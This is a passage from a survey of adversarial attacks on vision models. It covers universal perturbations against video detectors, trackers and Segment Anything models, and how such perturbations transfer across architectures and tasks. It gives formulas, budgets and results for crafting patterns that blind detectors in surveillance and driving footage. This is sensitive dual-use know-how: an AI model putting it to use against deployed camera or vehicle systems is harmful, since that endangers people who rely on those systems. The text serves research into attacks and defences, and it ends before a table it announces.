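Applying a single perturbation to every frame of a video avoids the flicker that results from computing a new one for each frame. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) also tried to make the perturbation a regular pattern that would blend into the background. When they penalised how many pixels changed and by how much, the attack instead produced patches that trailed behind moving objects.

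Their method treats each colour channel of the perturbation as a matrix and splits it into simple components:

$$\delta = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_* = \sum_i s_i$$

Here $u_i$ is a profile down the frame, $v_i$ is a profile across it, and $s_i \ge 0$ is the strength of the component. In a perturbation with only one component, every row is a scaled copy of the same row, so the pattern looks like woven horizontal and vertical bands and can't trace the outline of a person. The nuclear norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_*$ is the sum of the strengths. Penalising it pushes the weaker components to zero and leaves a few that span the frame.

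The rest of the objective makes Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines each object, draw wrong masks and lose confidence in its boxes. Jacob and colleagues averaged this loss over all frames of the clip and ran 100 steps. They then measured the number of boxes left after the attack as a percentage of the number before it. The figure was 6% on PETS 2009, a set of surveillance videos of pedestrians, and 19% on footage from a webcam above a crossroads in Coldwater, Michigan. The best of the earlier methods left 63% and 34%, with nuclear norms more than 40% higher. A version that kept only the strongest component, a single weave of bands, left 45% and 42%.

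The share of boxes is a coarse score, because a phantom box can take the place of a real one. The perturbation also has no fixed budget per pixel, so these results are not comparable with attacks at 8/255. It is "universal" only in a narrow sense, because the attacker computes the pattern from the same frames it will cover. The method also assumes a stationary camera. To attack a live camera, a pattern computed from old footage would have to work on new scenes, which the study did not test.

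### Trackers, and why false birds do little harm

Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating motion) to predict where each known object should be next, then match the detector's boxes with those objects. A false box that matches nothing may never become a tracked object, so errors in the detector's output don't necessarily cause errors in tracking.

*Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 combined with four trackers, using seven maps of the driving simulator CARLA and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack raises the confidence of all candidate boxes and shrinks them, which fills the frame with small false detections.

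They used two main scores:

$$\mathrm{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{missed objects} + \text{false boxes} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{real objects}}, \qquad \mathrm{HOTA} = \sqrt{\mathrm{DetA}\cdot\mathrm{AssA}}$$

DetA measures how well the system detects objects, and AssA measures how consistently it keeps their identities. MOTA can fall below zero because the number of false boxes has no limit.

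In the per-frame attack, the attacker updates the perturbation by one step on each of 300 consecutive frames. HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with YOLOv3 and to 25–27% with YOLOv4. The worst MOTA was −772.6%, or almost nine errors for every real object. The first few frames contained few false boxes because the perturbation took time to develop.

The universal version uses one fixed pattern, computed on a single map. It also lowered all the tracking scores, but generally by less than the per-frame attack did. This result somewhat favours the attacker, because Wu and colleagues chose the map whose pattern worked best across all seven.

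The false boxes were also mostly of classes that matter little on a road, birds for YOLOv3 and chairs for YOLOv4, because the attack optimises for confident detections of any class. A driving system mainly tracks vehicles and can discard small boxes with these labels before they reach the tracker. Wu and colleagues note that such filtering makes the attack less effective, and suggest giving it a target class. The object-fabrication attack had already used universal patterns to make detectors report people and riders, so filtering by class would offer little protection against an attacker who chose the class deliberately.

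### Segment Anything and its prompts

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, outlines objects without naming them. A user marks an object with a point or a box, and SAM returns a mask of the pixels that belong to it. A large image encoder turns the picture into features, a smaller network encodes the prompt, and a decoder combines the two into a mask. In "segment everything" mode, the software places a grid of points on the image and collects the mask for each point. SAM2 also works on video, following an object that the user marks in the first frame. SAM3 also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow bus", and outlines every matching object. SEEM, a separate model, takes points, boxes, text and audio, and can also label a whole image by class.

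The first attacks on SAM computed a perturbation for one image and one prompt, so a user could often get around them by clicking a different point.

### Attacking the image encoder alone

SAM's image encoder never sees the prompt. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, therefore attack only the encoder, and try to move its output as far as possible from the normal output:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{m}\big\lVert \phi(x_k+\delta)-\phi(x_k)\big\rVert_2^2$$

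Here $\phi(x_k)$ denotes the features the encoder computes for training image $x_k$. The attack needs no prompts, masks or labels. If the features are distorted enough, the decoder should fail for any prompt. Training on one image ($m=1$) gives a perturbation for that image, while training on many gives a universal one.

Croce and Hein used 100 training images and sampled ten at random at each step to limit overfitting. They also rescaled each image's gradient to the same length so that no single image could dominate the sum, which can happen in the averaged attack of Metzen and colleagues. The table gives SAM's mIoU on 589 objects from 100 other ADE20K images, with one point prompt per object. SAM does not predict classes, so mIoU here is an average over masks.

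| Perturbation | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each image | 59.9 | 16.7 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Universal | 59.9 | 59.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

At 1/255, the universal perturbation had almost no effect, while separate perturbations already removed most of the score. At 8/255, their scores differed by only four points. In "segment everything" mode, the universal perturbation usually left almost no masks and sometimes produced many tiny ones that matched no object.

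Croce and Hein then added the universal perturbation computed for SAM to SEEM's input images, at the same budget of 8/255. Most of SEEM's label maps stayed stable, especially with the larger of two backbones, and the rest became slightly worse. They judged this from example images and give no score. The poor transfer is more likely due to differences in the encoders' design and features than to SEEM being robust, since perturbations computed directly on SEEM for single images changed its predicted classes at only 1/255. A perturbation that works across all prompts on one model may therefore be useless against another.

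### SAM Meets UAP: making the pattern recognisable to the encoder

*SAM Meets UAP* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first adapted an existing attack that changes SAM's mask for one image, switching to a new training image at every step. It measured mIoU against SAM's own masks for the unperturbed images, so the score starts at 100%, whereas Croce and Hein compared masks with human labels. At 10/255, the universal perturbation reduced mIoU to 59.5% on 100 unseen images with random point prompts, while random noise of the same size reduced it to 87.0%.

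Han and colleagues suspected that the attack failed because its goal changed with every image. They replaced it with a goal that concerns the perturbation itself and borrowed a method called contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to related inputs and different features to unrelated ones. In their version the network stays fixed and the perturbation changes:

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_{+}/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k_{+}/\tau)+\sum_{i}\exp(q\cdot k_i/\tau)}$$

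- $q$ is the encoder's output for the perturbation alone.
- $k_+$ is its output for the perturbation added to a natural photograph.
- $k_i$ is its output for the $i$-th of up to 100 ordinary photographs.
- $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.1, that controls how much weight the most similar photographs get.

Each product is large when two sets of features point in the same direction. Lowering the loss therefore makes the encoder respond to the perturbation in the same way whatever the photograph, and differently from how it responds to ordinary photographs. The resulting perturbation reduced the mIoU to 15.0%.

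The photograph in $k_+$ is essential. It trains the perturbation under the conditions in which the attacker will use it. Han and colleagues measured an mIoU of 81.1% when they replaced the photograph with random noise, 85.1% when they cropped and resized the perturbation instead, and 61.6% with a colour shift.

They also measured the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for pairs of inputs, where 1 means the features point in the same direction. The perturbation alone and an attacked photograph, which is a photograph plus the perturbation, scored 0.87. A photograph and its attacked version scored only 0.40, lower than the 0.55 for two unrelated photographs. This fits Metzen and colleagues' explanation that a universal perturbation acts as a faint second image that overrides the first.

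Changing images at every step may not have caused the first failure, since Croce and Hein also did this and their attack worked. But they used ten images at a time and attacked the features instead of the masks, and either difference may explain why it worked.

The perturbation shrank masks towards the point when the prompt was a point, but enlarged and blurred them when it was a box. Han and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that the perturbation makes the output more uniform across the object and its surroundings. The growth under box prompts affects how to interpret later scores. If an object fills 60% of its box and the model fills in the whole box, the mask still has an IoU of 60%, even though the model has not separated the object from the background.

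### SAM2: the memory of earlier frames

Attacks that worked against SAM were much less effective against SAM2. Zhou and colleagues tested DarkSAM, a universal attack designed for SAM, on two video datasets with perturbations limited to 10/255. It reduced SAM's score by 98% but SAM2's by only 22%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to two mechanisms in SAM2. The model stores the user's prompt from the first frame and reuses it throughout the video, which keeps directing it to the right object. It also keeps features from several earlier frames in a memory bank and uses them to process each new frame. When the researchers perturbed only one frame in the middle of a video, the memory of the clean frames largely preserved the mask, but corrupting the earlier frames noticeably degraded the mask for the current frame.

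UAP-SAM2 adds the same pattern to every frame and optimizes it with three losses. The first pushes the model to label the object's pixels as background. The second moves the encoder's features for a frame away from their normal values and towards those of frames from other videos. The third makes the features of consecutive attacked frames differ, so that the features in the model's memory no longer match those of the current frame. To keep the pattern from depending on one prompt, the attack divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each.

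The table gives the mIoU of the smallest SAM2 model on video at 10/255. Without an attack, SAM2 models averaged above 76%. Zhou and colleagues computed one set of perturbations with point prompts and another with box prompts, but tested both with point prompts. "Best rival" is the strongest of seven other attacks, which they adapted to produce universal perturbations.

| Video dataset | UAP-SAM2, computed with points | Best rival | UAP-SAM2, computed with boxes | Best rival |
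|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 37.0 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 49.4 |
| DAVIS | 42.5 | 52.3 | 49.0 | 53.7 |
| MOSE | 33.7 | 50.8 | 49.1 | 53.5 |

UAP-SAM2 was the strongest attack each time, but SAM2 kept about half its score, far more than SAM kept under the encoder attack. The type of prompt used to compute the perturbations had no consistent effect. Perturbations computed with boxes seem weaker here, as expected when the test uses points, but on a slightly larger SAM2 model they were stronger, leaving an average score of 33.7% against 38.1% for those computed with points.

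### SAM3: the score for "is it there at all?"

SAM3 has to decide whether the thing a user names is in the picture before it can outline it. It computes a presence score for the whole image and a separate score for each candidate object, and multiplies them:

$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the raw score of candidate $i$, $p$ is the raw presence score, and $\sigma$ turns each into a probability. Suppose three buses have candidate probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the presence probability is 0.95. All three final scores exceed a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the presence probability to 0.5, the best score is 0.45 and SAM3 returns no bus at all.

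*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvPCS, which lowers both kinds of score towards a probability of 1%. Another loss term keeps the candidate probabilities similar across text, point and box prompts, so that the perturbation doesn't specialise in one type. Box prompts were the hardest to attack in early tests, so the loss for their candidate scores is given five times the weight.

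AdvPCS also searches for the prompts that are hardest to defeat. For text, a language model writes several phrases with similar meanings, and the attack keeps the one that gives the highest score. For points, it tries positions at the left, centre and right of the object. For boxes, it tries the normal box and versions enlarged by 15% and 30%. The attack then updates the perturbation against these worst cases, because a pattern that defeats the hardest prompt should also defeat easier ones. For video, a last term makes SAM3's memory change from frame to frame in a different direction than in the clean video.

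Zhou and colleagues computed the perturbations only on SA-CO, the dataset released with SAM3, at a budget of 10/255. The table shows mIoU on video before and after the attack, averaged over SAM3, its update SAM3.1 and the smaller EfficientSAM3.

| Dataset | Text prompts | Point prompts | Box prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-CO | 70.2 → 4.6 | – | – |
| YouTube-VOS | – | 75.8 → 17.5 | 77.9 → 37.3 |
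| MOSE | – | 62.9 → 15.8 | 65.9 → 27.3 |
| DAVIS | – | 67.6 → 25.9 | 77.0 → 42.0 |

Box prompts were the most robust on all three datasets that allow a comparison. A box gives the model the object's location and approximate size, which leaves less information for the perturbation to destroy. Some of the remaining score may also come from masks that simply fill the box. Text prompts appear to be the weakest, but the comparison is not like-for-like because the text results come only from the dataset that supplied the training videos.

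A second attack on SAM3 focuses on text prompts and covers more datasets. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) computes one perturbation from 100 images with up to four phrases each. Averaged over five image datasets, it reduced average precision for masks from 59.4% to 18.7% at 8/255, but only to 56.7% at 4/255.

Training with more phrases per image made the attack much stronger. It left 46.0% with one phrase, 37.2% with two and 18.7% with four. When Wang and colleagues trained with grids of points instead and tested with text, the best result was 26.4%, so a perturbation carries over from one type of prompt to another but loses some strength.

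In their tests, however, attacking the presence score alone had almost no effect, leaving 57.3%. Attacking the candidates' own scores left 37.5%, and attacking both left 18.7%. Removing the loss that distorts the image features weakened the attack more than removing any other part. An older attack, designed for the first SAM and models built on it, reached 21.8% when adapted to SAM3. The shared image encoder therefore seems to remain the main weakness, and the parts of the attack designed specifically for SAM3 add a few points.

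Wang and colleagues computed the perturbation on still images, but it also affected video. They added it to the first 14 frames of 15-frame clips and scored only the last, clean frame. Average precision on that frame fell from 53.9% to 43.6%. Perturbing only the first frame lowered average precision by about four points on the 14 clean frames that followed. SAM3's memory can carry errors forward, but a single perturbed frame does limited damage, as with SAM2.

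UAP-SAM2 performed very differently in the two SAM3 studies. In the AdvPCS tests, it was almost as strong as AdvPCS on SA-CO videos with text prompts, reducing SAM3's mIoU to 1.2%. Wang and colleagues found that it barely affected SAM3, whose average precision was still 56.8%. The budgets (10/255 and 8/255), datasets and metrics differ, but the amount of computation may matter more. Wang and colleagues gave every attack 200 updates, two on each of 100 images, while the AdvPCS tests ran 15 passes over 100 videos of 15 frames each. UAP-SAM2 may therefore have done poorly in Wang and colleagues' tests mainly because 200 updates are too few for it.

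## Does a perturbation carry over to other datasets, architectures and tasks?

An attacker without access to a system's weights often has to rely on transfer from a surrogate model. In tests on segmentation and detection models, the results have ranged from near-total failure of the target to no visible effect. The backbone seems to matter most. A strong perturbation usually does serious damage to models that share the surrogate's convolutional backbone, even if they perform a different task, and much less damage to other models. A transferred perturbation rarely makes the target produce the specific output the attacker wanted.

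### Two meanings of "cross-dataset"

Papers often use "cross-dataset transfer" for two different tests. In the first, the target model was trained on a different dataset than the surrogate, but the attacker adds the perturbation to the same image used to compute it. In the second, the attacker adds the perturbation to images that weren't used to compute it, and the model may stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish these as cross-training-dataset and cross-image transfer.

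Changing the training data shows whether an attacker needs the target's training data, while changing the test images shows whether the attacker needs to see the images the target will process. Metzen and colleagues changed only the images when they tried their Cityscapes perturbations on CamVid. Except for the adversarial patch experiment at the end, the experiments below test other models on the same images that the attacker used to compute the perturbations.

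### From other training data to another task

In 2017, Xie and colleagues used their DAG attack to compute a perturbation for each Pascal VOC test image on one network, then tested other networks on the perturbed images. The table lists some of their results, from the strongest transfer to the weakest. Scores are mIoU for DeepLab and mAP for Faster R-CNN. AlexNet, ZFNet and VGG are early classification networks used here as backbones.

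| What differs | Computed on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, partly shared | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, VOC 2007 | Same design, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 22.15 |
| Training data, no overlap | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, VOC 2007 | Same design, VOC 2012 | 56.03 | 25.40 |
| Segmentation design | FCN, VGG | DeepLab, VGG | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| Task | FCN, VGG | Faster R-CNN, VGG | 68.88 | 56.33 |
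| Backbone | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG | 69.14 | 66.01 |
| Segmentation design and backbone | FCN, VGG | DeepLab, ResNet-101 | 76.11 | 73.98 |
| Task and backbone | FCN, AlexNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG | 68.88 | 68.62 |

The attacker hardly needed the target's training images, since the target lost more than half its mAP even when the two training sets didn't overlap. Both sets come from Pascal VOC, though, with the same 20 classes and the same kind of photograph, so the result doesn't show how the attack would affect a target trained on something different, such as surveillance footage.

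Changing the backbone weakened the attack far more than changing the task. On the same 687 images, perturbations from the VGG segmenter lowered the VGG detector's accuracy by 12.6 points, while perturbations from a detector with a ZFNet backbone lowered it by only 2.3. Perturbations from the VGG detector were about as strong against the VGG segmenter, lowering its mIoU from 54.87% to 43.06%.

Raw performance drops are hard to compare across target models because some are easier to attack than others. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure that corrects for this. It divides the change that a transferred perturbation causes in the target's output by the change caused by a perturbation computed on the target itself.

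The same comparison can be made with mAP. The mAP of a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC 2007 fell from 58.70% to 3.61% under perturbations generated on that network, and to 30.41% under perturbations from the network trained on VOC 2012. The transferred perturbations caused 51% of the drop that the direct ones did. This share was 20% for perturbations transferred from the VGG segmenter to the VGG detector, and 5% for those transferred from the ZFNet detector to the VGG detector.

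In all four pairs of networks that differed only in the amount of training data, perturbations transferred better from the network trained on more data to the one trained on less than in the reverse direction. For the ZFNet detectors, the attack left mAP at 13.14% in that direction and 22.15% in the other. This may be because networks trained on more data are better surrogates or because those trained on less are easier targets, but these tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

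### Why adding perturbations together works

If perturbations are specific to a backbone, an attacker can compute one for each of several backbones and add them up. Xie and colleagues explain why this works by assuming that different architectures produce "roughly orthogonal" perturbations, meaning that a perturbation computed on network A hardly changes the scores of network B:

$$f^{B}(X + r_A) \approx f^{B}(X)$$

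Here $X$ is the image, $r_A$ is the perturbation computed on A, and $f^{B}$ denotes B's scores. If the same holds with A and B swapped, the image $X + r_A + r_B$ fools both networks, because A gives it about the same scores as $X + r_A$, and B gives it about the same scores as $X + r_B$.

"Orthogonal" is a geometric term meaning "at right angles". Suppose that only movement in one direction affects A's scores, and only movement orthogonal to it affects B's. Adding the two perturbations moves the image the full distance in both directions, so neither weakens the other.

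Xie and colleagues tested whether perturbations carry over, using ones from two detectors and two segmenters. The sum of all four perturbations left these networks with scores between 4.5% and 5.9%, compared with 4.0% to 7.2% when each network was attacked with only its own perturbation.

The sizes of the perturbations also fit the geometric picture. The four perturbations had root-mean-square sizes of about 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 levels per pixel. Their sum would measure about 2.4 levels if they all pointed the same way, and about 1.2 if they were at right angles to one another. Xie and colleagues report about 1.0 for the sum. This is only a rough check, because the averages come from different sets of images.

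The summed perturbation reduced the mAP of an R-FCN detector with a ResNet-101 backbone from 80.20% to 64.52%, even though that network was not used to generate any part of the sum. The test used only 110 images because the others overlapped with training data.

Orthogonality can't explain this last result, because if the four perturbations had no effect on other architectures, their sum would have none on R-FCN either. Each perturbation alone had a small effect, lowering R-FCN's mAP by 3.1 to 6.3 points. These drops add up to 19.4 points, and the combined perturbation lowered mAP by 15.7.

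A larger test, on 4,952 images, gave a similar result. Two perturbations lowered the score of the same R-FCN design by 3.4 and 5.3 points when applied separately, and by 10.8 points when combined. Weak transfer from several surrogates therefore roughly adds up.

Part of the gain from summing perturbations may come from size, since the sum is larger than any single perturbation. Size alone isn't enough, because shuffling the rows and columns of the combined perturbations removed nearly all of their effect. But the published results don't include a test of a single perturbation scaled up to the size of the sum, which would have shown how much the variety of surrogates contributes.

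### The negative results of 2018

A year later, Xiao and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about segmentation. They trained three copies of a dilated residual network, a convolutional segmenter, from different initial weights. They computed perturbations that made one copy label a street scene's pixels to form a picture of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty. The attacked copy gave at least 96% of pixels the intended label, but the effect rarely transferred to the other two. Tests with other segmenters, other target pictures and a second driving dataset gave similar results.

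Xiao and colleagues used DAG as one of their two attacks, and their networks shared an architecture, the setting in which Xie and colleagues had found the strongest transfer. The results conflict largely because the two papers define success differently. Xie and colleagues counted any loss of accuracy, whereas Xiao and colleagues measured how closely the second network's output matched the chosen picture. A network can mislabel most of an image without its output matching a target picture, such as a cat. Similarly, PSPNet failed under Metzen and colleagues' static perturbation, but its output did not show the intended street.

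The starting weights may also affect transfer. Xie and colleagues' networks probably started from the same public backbone weights and kept many of the same features after further training, whereas Xiao and colleagues deliberately started each copy of their network from different weights. If this difference matters, perturbations may transfer because networks share learned features, and a shared architecture may not be enough.

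Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to segmentation itself. They suggest that a perturbation may concentrate on one region of the image, and that different networks use the surrounding context differently. As a control, they trained classifiers with the same architectures and found that perturbations did transfer between them. But this control used small pictures of digits and objects and a different attack, so it doesn't isolate the effect of segmentation.

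Later results cast doubt on the claim that transfer between segmenters is generally rare. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, perturbations generated on one FCN nearly disabled seven other convolutional segmenters.

The other negative result concerns perturbations made for classifiers. Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, attacked ImageNet classifiers and ran the perturbed images through Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet (a one-stage detector) and Mask R-CNN. They saw no discernible change in the output, even though the detectors used the same types of backbone as some of the classifiers. They support this with a few example images and report no mAP scores.

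Gurbaxani and Mishra attribute the failure to cropping. In one of their examples, a perturbation made a classifier label a dog as a tennis ball with 76% confidence. Cutting one row of pixels from the image lowered the confidence to 50%, and cutting slightly more brought back a dog label. They argue that a detector weakens the perturbation in the same way when it cuts out each object and classifies it separately.

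Faster R-CNN passes the whole image through its backbone and crops the resulting features, and RetinaNet doesn't crop at all. Resizing is a more likely cause than cropping. The images in this test were 224 by 224 pixels, and detectors usually enlarge images that small. Gurbaxani and Mishra found that magnification also removed the perturbation's effect.

The attacks were also poorly suited to transfer. Two of them targeted a specific wrong class, and the third, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, which leaves little margin for fooling a different network. Perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 classifier failed even against another classifier, VGG16. When Gurbaxani and Mishra started from an image that fooled ResNet-50 and perturbed it further to attack VGG16, the result fooled both networks but was more visibly distorted. This is a step-by-step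 version of adding perturbations together.

### Shared backbones in newer models

More recently, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested six detectors and five instance segmentation models, which outline each object separately. They attacked each model with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255, then ran all eleven on the attacked images. The images were 1,000 street scenes from the driving dataset BDD100K, which they had also used to fine-tune every model. The experiment therefore tests whether a perturbation transfers to other architectures and tasks, but not whether it transfers to new images or to models trained on very different data.

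The table gives the mAP of seven of the models under three of the attacks. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are convolutional backbones of different depths, and Swin-T and PVT are transformers. Mask R-CNN and Mask2Former are the instance segmentation models.

| Model tested | No attack | Attack on Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Attack on RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Attack on Faster R-CNN, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
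| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 18.4 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 10.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 7.1 |

Perturbations from the Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 nearly disabled a RetinaNet with the same backbone, but a Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone kept more than half its score. The perturbations also transferred well to ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same backbone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for transfer than the rest of the architecture, which agrees with the VGG results from 2017.

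The transformer models fit this conclusion less well. Mask2Former and one of the Faster R-CNNs share the Swin-T backbone, yet perturbations from that Faster R-CNN harmed Mask2Former barely more than those from the RetinaNet with ResNet-50. In the other direction, perturbations from Mask2Former left the Swin-T Faster R-CNN with 22.4% mAP, or 70% of its normal score. The evidence for the backbone's importance therefore comes mostly from ResNets. As in the older tests, models with the same backbone may also have started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the weights.

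The choice of surrogate affected transfer even among models with the same backbone. Perturbations from RetinaNet did more damage than those from the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN to every other model in the table, including the ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN, whose design is closer to the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN's than to RetinaNet's.

Transfer between tasks is less impressive here than it looks, because Mask R-CNN is essentially a Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects. Even so, perturbations from the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN made that model report many more nonexistent riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did, so the attacker could not count on the same false objects appearing in both outputs.

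The perturbation budget was also 16/255, twice the usual 8/255. Perturbations from the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN reduced Mask R-CNN's mAP from 19.8% to 1.5% at that budget, to 6.2% at 8/255, and to 13.4% at 4/255.

These results matter for systems that run several tasks on one backbone to save computation, as some driving systems do. Chen and colleagues suggest that giving each task its own backbone may be more secure. Building on a popular public backbone also makes it easier for an outsider to find a good surrogate.

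### Weaker transfer in a larger comparison

Nguyen and colleagues found much less transfer, and little benefit from a shared backbone. They tested all 49 combinations of seven surrogates and seven targets on 500 COCO images, with the EBAD attack limited to ten steps and a budget of 10/255. All the detectors were trained on COCO, so only the architecture changed. The attack removed 4.4% to 11.1% of a target's mAP, averaged over the six surrogates other than the target.

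Four of the seven detectors used a ResNet-50 backbone. These four lost an average of 9.9% of their mAP to perturbations crafted on one another and 7.9% to perturbations crafted on the three detectors with other backbones. Perturbations transferred best from Faster R-CNN to RetinaNet, where they removed 19% of mAP, but no surrogate removed more than 9% from DETR or from FCOS, which is a one-stage detector like RetinaNet.

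The difference from Chen and colleagues' results probably comes from attack strength. When computed on the model being attacked, forty steps of PGD at 16/255 removed almost all of most models' performance, while EBAD removed only 8% to 43%. If a perturbation barely works on its own surrogate, it will do little damage to another model, even one with the same backbone.

Measures of transfer can be misleading when the direct attack is weak. DETR lost between 7.2% and 8.8% of its mAP to perturbations from other detectors and 8% to its own, so transfer was nearly perfect by the measure that compares transferred damage with direct damage. But random noise within the same budget removed 5.5% in a separate test on 5,000 images, so most of the loss may have had little to do with the attack's calculations. The small YOLOv3, by contrast, lost 43% to its own perturbations and only 4.4% on average to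 those from other detectors, so a detector's resistance to transferred attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to a white-box attack.

Nguyen and colleagues also computed perturbations on two or four surrogates at once, using a RetinaNet's outputs to adjust them, and tested them on a wide range of detectors. The table shows the percentage of mAP lost by some of these detectors, none of which was used in the attack.

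| Detector | Random noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| GLIP, Swin-L (text query) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B (text query) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

Using four surrogates did more damage to every detector, consistent with the additive effect Xie and colleagues found. The two text-queried detectors lost the least. RTMDet-L, another newer design, lost about as much as the small YOLOv3 but far less than Faster R-CNN and DETR. These newer detectors may have lost little only because the four surrogates were all older designs (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, SSD and FCOS).

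Nguyen and colleagues partly tested this possibility by using YOLOv3 and a small version of GLIP together as surrogates. The resulting perturbations still reduced the newer detectors' performance less than those made with the four older surrogates. But the new perturbations reduced the small GLIP's own performance by only 13%, so a stronger attack on a modern surrogate might transfer better to the newer detectors.

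Accuracy fell most on small objects. With four surrogates, the ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN lost 33% of its mAP on objects covering less than 32 by 32 pixels and 21% on large ones. Grounding DINO lost 14% and 3.5%, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the effect of random noise by object size, so small objects may be more sensitive to any disturbance, not just an adversarial one.

### Patches made for classifiers

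*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested transfer across different images, training data, architectures and tasks. It used ten adversarial patches that other researchers had optimised against three small ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. The patches also worked on other classifiers, lowering VGG-16's accuracy from 78% to 46%, though a vision transformer lost only about two percentage points.

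Kumar and Agarwal then placed the patches in COCO images and ran five detectors on them, first with the patches alone and then with natural types of noise added. The table gives the mAP.

| Detector | No attack | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
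| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

Kumar and Agarwal conclude that the combination of patch and noise transfers from classification to detection. But they did not test the detectors with noise alone, so the large drops in the last column don't establish this. The noise imitates ordinary camera faults and isn't computed to fool any model, but it could account for most of the additional loss of 13 to 18 points.

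The patches alone lowered the detectors' scores by 3.0 to 4.4 points. Kumar and Agarwal did not compare them with plain patches of the same size, so some of that loss may come from covering part of the scene.

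## Methods that make perturbations transfer better

A perturbation computed on one network, the surrogate, often does little harm to another because it exploits details peculiar to the surrogate. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this with overfitting, when a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. The perturbation is what the attacker trains, the surrogate acts as the training set, and the target network acts as the test set. Techniques that help networks generalise should therefore help perturbations transfer.

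In one test, ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced the mIoU of the surrogate, a DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-50 backbone, to 9.4% on Pascal VOC. The same adversarial images reduced the mIoU of a DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone from about 78% to 42.3%, and that of an FCN with a VGG backbone from about 65% to 56.8%.

Momentum changes the direction of each PGD step, and varying the input changes the image on which the attacker computes the gradient. Ensemble attacks use several surrogate models, feature-level attacks replace the loss, and SegTrans hides most of the image so that the surrogate has less context to use.

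### Steadier steps and varied inputs

PGD discards each gradient after using it, so a single step can follow a quirk of the surrogate. Momentum keeps a running total instead:

$$g^{(k+1)} = \mu\,g^{(k)} + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1}$$

The attack then steps in the direction of the sign of $g$. The constant $\mu$, often set to 1, controls how much of the old total remains, and the division gives each gradient the same overall size. If three gradients for a pixel value are +1, +1 and −1.5 after this rescaling, PGD reverses direction on the third step. With $\mu = 1$ the total is still +0.5, so the momentum attack keeps its direction. Nesterov momentum refines this by computing the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction the attack is already moving.

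At some steps of the attack, input diversity resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros. A perturbation that still works after these changes can't depend on the exact position of each pixel. The translation-invariant attack blurs the gradient, which approximates averaging it over many slightly shifted copies of the image.

The table shows mIoU after attacks with these methods in He and colleagues' test. The last column is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the noise grows. Changing every pixel value by the full 8 levels gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB.

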